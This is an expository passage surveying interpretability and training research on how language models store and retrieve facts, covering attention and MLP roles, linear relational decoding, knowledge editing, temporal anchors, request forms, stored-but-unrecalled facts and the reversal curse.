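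The requested attribute was usually far from the top of this list. Its average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, so the attention heads must do more than copy the most prominent word. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector to the final position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3% of the prompts.

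Some attention heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked the subject's tokens directly to the attribute. This fits with Lv and colleagues' finding that a head in GPT-2 small encodes some capital cities.

In about a third of prompts, no single attention layer ranked the answer first. Several layers may each have contributed part of the answer, which this test would miss. The relative importance of attention and MLP layers may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-based models, but found that facts were more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

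### A nearly linear readout

If the subject's state already contains the attribute, extracting it might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single formula per relation could replace all the remaining layers:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token, and o is the final state from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the vector b belong to one relation, such as "plays the instrument", and are the same for every subject. The number β corrects for W underestimating how much o changes. To get W, the researchers calculated how small changes to s would change o for eight example subjects and averaged the results, rather than training W to give right answers.

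They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and counted how often the formula predicted the same first token as the full model for new subjects. It did so more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. For the CEOs of companies, neither this formula nor the other linear methods they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A model may therefore need quite different computations to retrieve two facts that look alike.

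The formula also works in reverse. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar". Inverting W gives the change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should turn the answer into "guitar". For nearly all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the formula correctly predicted the model's answer. This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

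A fact can be present in the subject's state even when the model doesn't produce it. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", then left the same sentence for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the formula to the subject's state at its last mention, the top answer was true 54% of the time.

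Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why the formula works much better for some relations than others in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the formula matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for capital cities but only 7.5% for a person's father. They measured how prominent each answer already was in the subject's state, using only the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for". Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success, even though it used no information about the relation. The formula may therefore work mainly when the model already associates the answer with the subject's name.

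The number of possible answers also affects how well the formula does. It did better than the score predicted for the gender of a first name, which has only two options, and worse for parents and CEOs, which have hundreds. The test also overstates some of the formula's success because it checks only the first token, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

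### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and then editing it at various layers. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range people usually edit.

If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the strongest effect. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

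Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the maximum possible change on average, so there was little variation at that layer for tracing to explain. But tracing also predicted success poorly with other editing methods and other measures of success. Knowing a fact's location made almost no difference even when the researchers tried erasing or strengthening facts, where it ought to help. Tracing predicted success best when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

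Causal tracing correctly picked out the subject's last token as an important position, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues object to inferring that a layer must store a fact because editing that layer changes the fact. Each layer adds to a running sum, so one large addition can override what several other layers contributed. They hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

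### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues look for the layers needed for each fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they start by finding the earliest layer at which Merkel's hidden state is enough for the model to answer "German". To test a layer, they copy the state from that layer into all later layers at the same position, so that those layers don't change it. In their example, the model first answers correctly when they copy the state from layer 9.

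They then work out which of the earlier layers the model can do without. Starting with the initial vectors for Merkel's name, they try to skip as many layers as possible. They pass Merkel's vectors directly to the next layer on the path and give the skipped layers hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The skip succeeds if the model still answers "German".

In the example, a jump straight to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", which is right for Gates. A jump to layer 4 works, so the researchers keep that layer, let it process Merkel's vectors as usual, and look for the longest jump from its output, which reaches layer 8. They repeat this until the state is sufficient. The result is a path, a set of layers that can together produce the answer.

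They also ran the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found in the first step. This often turned up a second path through different layers. The averages below come from 2,000 prompts per model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the first path, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
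| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most first paths therefore had no gaps in Llama but had some in Qwen. In both models, the alternative paths were longer, ended deeper and had much larger gaps. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one still gave the right answer.

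These results complicate the first step of the three-step account, because no single set of layers is responsible for enrichment. The finished state is also often not enough by itself. When the researchers supplied it to all the later layers but used Gates's states in the earlier ones, Llama no longer gave the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later positions must therefore sometimes also get information about the subject from intermediate layers, before enrichment is complete.

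It is therefore hard to say that a fact is in one place. Hochman and colleagues suggest that, because several steps are needed, an edit can work by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there, and that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing facts along the paths they found.

The search is designed to favour long jumps. A gap shows that the model can produce the answer without those layers, but they may still contribute in a normal run. The model may use the alternative paths only when someone intervenes. The depth of these paths also depends on how the skipped layers are filled. With Merkel's own most recent state instead of Gates's, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, though their length barely changed. Because each step is a whole layer, the method can't separate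 the contributions of attention and the MLP.

### One subject, one relation and two answers

The prompts so far have one right answer for each subject and relation. But "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several, depending on the date, including Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how the year changes a model's answer to prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

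Their prompts came from TempLAMA, a dataset built from the public knowledge base Wikidata. It pairs each subject and relation with years from 2010 to 2020. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They kept a subject and relation only if the answer changed over the decade and the model got at least two different answers right. Each prompt began with five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years.

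Niwa and colleagues first used attention knockout to find out which positions need to attend to the year. Blocking the subject's tokens from attending to it in the early to middle layers made the right answer less likely. Blocking the final position ("for") had the same effect from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the other relation token, "played", made little difference. The effects appeared in the same order in all four models. They concluded that the year influences the answer by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the final position.

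For the route through the subject, they used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the year. In the Ronaldo example, this means running the 2020 prompt but replacing the hidden state at the subject's last token with the one from the 2010 prompt. Across the dataset, this raised the score of the answer for the year the hidden state came from and lowered the score of the answer for the year in the prompt. The scores of any other answers the subject had in other years hardly changed.

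This result could also arise if the year adds the same "2010" signal to every subject's state and later layers combine that signal with the stored facts. To test this, the researchers estimated the signal by averaging the difference between the 2010 and 2020 states over other subjects. They added this average to the subject's 2020 state and compared the effect with that of the real 2010 state. In both cases, they stopped every position from attending to the year, so that the model could get it only from the subject's state.

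The generic signal produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject. By the time the model has processed Ronaldo's name, its state at that position already favours the club he played for that year.

The final position still has to extract the right kind of information from this state. Niwa and colleagues looked for attention heads whose attention to the subject changed more when they swapped the relation (such as "played for" with "was attending") than when they swapped the year. They chose the top 10% of heads using four fifths of the facts and tested them on the remaining fifth. They removed only what each head passed from the subject's last token to the final position, leaving the rest of its output in place.

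| Model | Gap closed by the real state | Gap closed by the generic year signal | Right answers lost without these heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37% | 8% | 63% |
| Qwen | 30% | 8% | 52% |
| Ministral | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| DeepSeek | 24% | −1% | 67% |

The "gap" is the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model prefers one year's answer to the other's. As a control for the last column, the researchers removed the contributions of random heads that were in the same layers and normally passed on a similar amount. This lost only 8% to 12% of right answers. Removing heads that responded more to the year than to the relation lost even fewer, 2% to 5%. On this route, then, the year affects what the subject's state contains, and the relation affects which heads extract it. This fits the last step of the three-step account well.

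The final position can also attend directly to the year. At every layer, the researchers replaced what it received from the year in one run with what it received in the other, which closed 37% to 49% of the gap. When they also held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed, the same change closed at most 1%. The information from the year therefore has to pass through MLP layers at the final position before it shifts the model towards either answer. The preference for the right answer appeared mainly in the upper layers. The late MLP layer that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small had a similar role.

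The two routes contribute largely independently. When Niwa and colleagues opened each route separately, the two gains summed to within 5% of the gain from opening both together in three models, and fell 7% short of it in DeepSeek. Weakening the route through the subject did not strengthen the direct one. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect, and the rest depended on other positions attending to the year.

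Most prompts used both routes, but the balance varied with the relation. The route through the subject provided 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political and other positions a person held, but only 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. For a question like the one about Ronaldo, the direct route usually contributes more. Facts that relied more on one route in one model mostly did so in the others, so the difference probably comes from the facts themselves, but the researchers don't know what causes it.

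The findings come from short English prompts in one format, with the year first. The route through the subject depends on this order, because the subject's tokens can attend only to what comes before them. In "Cristiano Ronaldo played in 2010 for", the year would come too late to change the state at his name. Niwa and colleagues also studied only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results don't explain why a model sometimes gives the right answer for a different year.

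## One fact asked for in different forms

Niwa and colleagues changed the year in their prompts and kept the wording fixed. Changing only the wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. After fine-tuning on "The capital of X is Y", a model may correctly complete "The capital of X is" but fail after "- Capital of X:". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, call these different ways of asking for a fact "request forms". The model may fail because it learned the fact only weakly, or because it never learned to retrieve facts through that form. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a fact and its form together, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

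### The same facts after different practice

Jang and colleagues separated the two by training in two stages. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 of the pairs, written only as statements such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same amount of text, with the same pairs written as statements and in four other forms: "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question and answer marked Q and A, and an exchange between a user and an assistant.

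In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text, which gave the other 1,000 pairs only as statements, about 11 times each. The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of these new facts in eight forms. An answer counted as correct if it began with the right capital. The results are averages over eight training runs.

| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (trained form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
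| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The two models had learned the new facts roughly equally well. In the trained form, they also gave similar probabilities to the right answer, so weak learning can't explain the zeros.

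The form "- Capital of X:" is hardly a new kind of request, since it differs from a practised form only by a dash. But the five-form model had never seen the new countries in any form that ends with a colon. It had learned to retrieve facts through such forms before it learned these facts. The benefit was mostly limited to forms close to the practised ones. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form, and they improved only a little. One form got worse.

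The statement-only model still scored 0.0% on "- Capital of X:" in every run after four times as much training on the new facts. Practice on other facts helped, even when those facts were false. The model later answered 63.9% of these requests correctly when the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, and 90.0% when it taught currencies instead of capitals. These two versions of the first stage used fewer forms and different amounts of text, so the wrong answers may not explain the difference between them.

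Writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage also raised accuracy on the rest, which still appeared only as statements, from 0.0% to 38.1%. Writing the same share as reworded statements raised it only to 0.3%. Varied wording had made a large difference in the biography experiments, but here the gain depended on which wordings the model saw.

### The last words before the answer

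The statement-only model's failures depended mostly on how the request ended. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before a request had little effect.

Jang and colleagues also tested 16 forms chosen in advance, and counted how many tokens at the end of each matched the end of "The capital of X is". Average accuracy was 2% when only "is" matched, 42% with two matching tokens, 59% with three and 97% with four. The wording of the relation also mattered. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both match in their last two tokens, but the model answered 89.1% of the first correctly and 8.5% of the second.

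The associative-memory formula offers a possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test. If the hidden state just before the answer acts as a key, training on a single wording stores each fact under a key that partly reflects how that wording ends. A request with another ending produces a different key, which may overlap too little with the stored one to retrieve the answer.

### Changing the state before the answer

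Jang and colleagues use the term "context state" for the hidden state at the last position of the request. To test its role, they gave the statement-only model "- Capital of X:" and, after four of its 24 layers, replaced the context state with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy in the trained form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy did not recover when they used a random state of the same size or replaced the state at the country's name instead.

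A state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well (95.1%), as did one from a prompt about currencies (94.6%), so the new state did not simply supply the answer.

Part of the effect comes from simply turning the colon into "is". Swapping the state before the first layer, which amounts to retyping the last token, gave 94.8%. After four layers, a state from "The weather today is", which names no country, still restored 73.4%. After six layers it restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about other countries restored at least 70%, so by that depth the useful part of the state is no longer just the last word.

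Much of the effect comes from a single direction in the space of hidden states. This direction is the average difference between the states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", so it contains nothing specific to capitals. Adding it to the state for "- Capital of X:" raised accuracy to 92.1%. A direction calculated from people's birth years worked almost as well for capitals, at 91.0%.

These interventions show that the context state controls whether the model retrieves a fact it has already learned. To find out whether the state also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same sentences. Just before each new capital, they usually shifted the context state towards the average state for a list, key-value or question form, using shifts they had calculated from the first-stage facts. After training, they tested the model without shifting the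 state, using forms such as "The capital of X:".

| Model and facts | No shift in training | Random shift | Targeted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that a model's state when it learns a fact affects which requests can later retrieve it. The researchers calculated the shifts without using the tested form, but the forms they did use also end in a colon, so the model didn't have to generalise far. Random shifts helped too, especially in Qwen, so perhaps any variation in the state makes a fact less dependent on one exact key.

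The experiments fine-tuned models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short, mostly fictional facts. The results also depend on a model's earlier pretraining. When both stages contained only statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the "- Capital of X:" requests, while the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B answered 4.0%. Adding the "is" direction raised Qwen's score to 99.3%. But Qwen still scored 94.4% with the full correction minus that direction, so it must have other ways to handle the request.

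### Memorising first and learning to answer later

Models can also practise after they have learned the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught models fictional facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". There were five relations, each with its own token and 100 facts. The researchers trained the models on all the facts 20 times, then trained them again on half the facts with an ordinary prompt instead of the token.

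In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single pass with one such prompt per relation raised average accuracy on new wordings from 36% to 76%. For facts left out of this second phase, the probability of the right answer after the practised prompt rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The general pattern held in eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The accuracy scoring was more lenient than that of Jang and colleagues, because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

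More memorisation made the facts easier to use, even after recall with the token was perfect. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second phase was 89% with 6 passes of rote learning and 98% with 10. After 20 passes, practising on just one fact for eight passes gave 76% accuracy.

When the model memorised pairs of names without the token between them, the later training didn't carry over to new wordings. With the token, the hidden states for "Gene Finley [X]" and for ordinary questions about the same relation became more similar during the second phase, while their similarity to unrelated prompts didn't change. Wu and colleagues infer that the model had learned what the token means. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the hidden states.

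The new form can differ in meaning from the old one. After the model had memorised 100 facts of the form "A is the mother of B", the researchers trained it on 50 of the pairs to claim that A was abusing B. The model extended this claim to the other 50 pairs and still correctly identified the mother.

### Mixed against two-stage training

Later practice had worked much less well for Allen-Zhu and Li's unvaried biographies, in which a fact could depend on all the text before it, not just on a name and one token. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that this matters.

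They fine-tuned pretrained models on similar fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people, and again tested them on questions about the half of those people left out of the question training. The models trained either on the biographies first and then the questions (two-stage training), or on both together (mixed training).

In a shorter version of the study, presented at a Japanese conference in 2026, Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B answered 35.9% of the test questions correctly after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Pythia-2.8B answered 10.5% and 48.9%. Both trained versions of Llama could complete about 97% of the attributes in the original biographies, so they had stored the facts about equally well.

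The two-stage Llama model did worst on attributes that came later in the biography. It correctly answered 78.9% of questions about the date of birth, which came first, 47.8% about the birth city, which came second, and only 16.4% about the employer, which came fifth. The mixed model correctly answered 64.8% of the questions about employers.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the hidden states that biographies and questions produce for the same fact. For jobs, they counted the two states as consistent for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. In Llama, the mismatch nearly disappeared when they cut the biography down to the person's name and the sentence about the job. The length of the preceding text therefore seems to matter more than whether the text is a statement or a question.

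This is weaker evidence than swapping the states. The researchers compared the states only within a subspace, which they chose partly to make the differences small for correct answers and large for wrong ones, so it isn't surprising that consistency there separates success from failure. The difference between the two kinds of training is more informative, as is the finding about shortened biographies, which came from a simple classifier and not this subspace.

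### Larger models and longer texts

The order of training also matters for real text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 70B on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and tested it with questions about articles for which it had seen no questions in training.

| Training of Llama-2 70B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
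| None on these articles | 17.2% |
| Articles first, then questions about other articles | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed | 57.1% |
| Questions first, then the same questions with their articles, then the new articles | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 78.2% |

Practising retrieval before learning the facts therefore worked best, as it did in the experiments on capitals. But practising on questions alone before the articles gave only 49.7%, so much of the benefit came from also seeing the articles that answered those questions.

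Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on facts written as question-answer pairs, articles or steps in a chain of reasoning, with about the same amount of text per fact. The models usually did best when the test resembled the training text, but question-answer pairs were better training than articles even for filling a gap in an article. Models that could answer direct questions about a fact often failed to use it as a step in a longer problem.

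The form of the training text also affects how well a model can use a fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. When the models had seen each fact only as the same sentence in two fixed formats, the share of answers that contained the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

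The form of later training also affected how well a model recalled older facts. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, it still answered about 46% of questions about the first fact correctly if the later facts came with varied examples, but only about 8% if they came as repeated sentences. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

In a longer sequence of 20 facts taught as repeated sentences, the model often failed every question about an earlier fact. Even then, a sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned that fact. Some trace of these facts therefore remained in the weights, although the sentence's higher probability doesn't prove that any prompt could still retrieve the answer.

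## Facts that are stored but not recalled, and why thinking helps

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a fact that a model has stored but can't recall from one it never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures the two separately with a benchmark called WikiProfile. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

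### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. An automated pipeline wrote ten questions about each fact, checked them with web search, and discarded the fact if any question was ambiguous.

Two questions test storage. In both, the model is given the Wikipedia text up to just before the words "Bobby Paterson", typically about 100 words. It then has to continue the text in one and answer a question about the bassist's name in the other. Four more questions test knowledge, without the Wikipedia text. The answer is the bassist in two of them (direct questions) and the band in the other two (reverse questions). Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday wording. The last four questions are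 multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Another model compared the answers with the correct one. The grade for a question q is:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly correct answers don't count, so three correct answers, one incorrect and four vague ones give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

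A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions without thinking. It counts as known if the model passes all four knowledge questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the models:

| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
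| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models tested, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having stored them (the study's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). With thinking, they failed to recall 11% and 12%.

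The researchers conclude that making a model larger mainly improves storage and doesn't necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma3 family, recall failures did make up a growing share of all facts as storage improved. But the larger models also recalled a larger share of what they had stored. Dividing direct recall by the total stored gives 6% for the 1B model and 47% for the 27B model, so size seems to improve both storage and recall.

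Rarity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data, so the true effect of rarity could be larger.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) attributes errors on obscure topics to limited capacity instead. In tests on scholarly references, recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and the topic's frequency in training data. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Both accounts could be right. The curve doesn't show whether a missing reference is absent from the weights or just hard to retrieve, and an obscure reference is more likely to be absent than a fact from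 the top of a Wikipedia page.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two storage questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. These rules alone would create a gap between the number of facts stored and the number known. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, with or without the Wikipedia text. It would pass at least one storage question for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four knowledge questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). About a third of the facts would appear to be stored but inaccessible, even though the Wikipedia text had made no difference.

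Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. The results for each direction show its size better. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If passing the direct questions were enough to count as knowing a fact, the share of stored facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would fall from about 35% to 17%. About half of the 35% therefore comes from requiring both directions, and some of the rest comes from requiring both wordings.

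The researchers also checked whether their results depended on their methods. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, the strongest models still passed the storage test for nearly all facts, and could recall over 10% of facts only with thinking. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled answers. In 104 statistical tests, the wording of a question made no significant difference to how often models passed.

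This last check compares overall pass rates. A model could pass both wordings equally often but fail on different facts with each, and the all-four rule would count both sets of failures. Both wordings were also complete questions, so they were more alike than many of the request forms Jang and colleagues compared.

A model might also pass the storage test by guessing, because the Wikipedia text narrows down the answer. The pipeline was designed to avoid easily guessed facts. Gemma3-1B passed for only 14% of facts, so the text alone is rarely enough to guess the answer, although a stronger model may be better at guessing from it.

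Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found evidence of inaccessible facts that does not depend on these definitions. They asked 16 open models trivia questions and gave them the first token of the correct answer to continue from. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

A first token also gives away information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after seeing a "P". To control for this, the researchers gave each question a wrong first token as well, taken from the answer to another question of the same type. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the right token wasn't among the model's likely candidates. The four models in this test continued the right token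 more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore seem to involve stored knowledge, but the preference for the right token is modest.

### Asking for a fact in reverse

Recall can fail completely when a question reverses the order in which a model learned the parts of a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first.

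| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one when given the description. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is specific to facts learned in training.

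GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

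The associative-memory formula gives a simple explanation. The matrix v kᵀ returns the value v when multiplied by its key k. Multiplying it by v gives v (kᵀ v), which is v scaled by how much k and v overlap, rather than k.

The asymmetry was much smaller in WikiProfile, perhaps because the training data stated many of the facts in both orders. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. The asymmetry disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that models associate the two entities in both directions, and that the reversal curse is therefore a failure of recall.

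This doesn't quite follow, because the multiple-choice question names the right answer. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed could go through the four bands and recall the bassist of each, which needs only the forward association, from band to bassist. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that models answered reversed questions only when training had explicitly required them to predict the original subject. The models' internal representations were consistent with two separate entries for a fact, one for each direction.

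### A remedy that changes the training data

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. The models then did much better on questions that asked for facts in the reverse direction, but the method requires training on reversed text.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They prove that this can work in a simplified one-layer transformer, assuming that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites and that attention stays fixed.

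A two-by-two matrix for one couple shows the idea, leaving out the relation. The columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob. Learning "Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The reverse association, from Bob to Alice, is an unknown number y:

| Training data | Row for Alice | Row for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | (0, y) | (1, 0) |
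| Forward fact and identity sentences | (1, y) | (1, 1) |

No training sentence determines y. But of the matrices that fit the data, gradient descent in this simplified model favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. For positive y, the norm of the first matrix is 1 + y, so training favours y = 0 and the model learns no reverse association. With the identity sentences, the norm of the second matrix is about 2.24 when y = 0 but falls to its minimum of 2 when y = 1, so training favours including the reverse association.

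The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly paired couples. Adding the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help in this real model. Adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" did help. The model then correctly completed about 50% of prompts such as "The wife of Bob is", compared with almost none when trained only on the forward facts.

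No sentence stated that Bob's wife is Alice, but the model had to predict "Alice" after a phrase about a wife. This is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to learn to predict the original subject.

The remedy is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and ranged from 12% to 55% across the values tested. The model sometimes learned the shortcut of copying the name in the question, and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

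### Recognition comes before recall

WikiProfile's multiple-choice results show that a model can recognise an answer it doesn't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how this difference develops in training. They trained eight open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) on 150 invented facts, each worded in ten ways. One was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

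The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. In most cases, the gap between recognition and recall narrowed with more training. Training on unrelated facts widened it again, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more gradually. When the researchers replaced the original facts with new versions, the models produced the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct.

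Larger commercial models show a similar difference for facts that appear less often in training data. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

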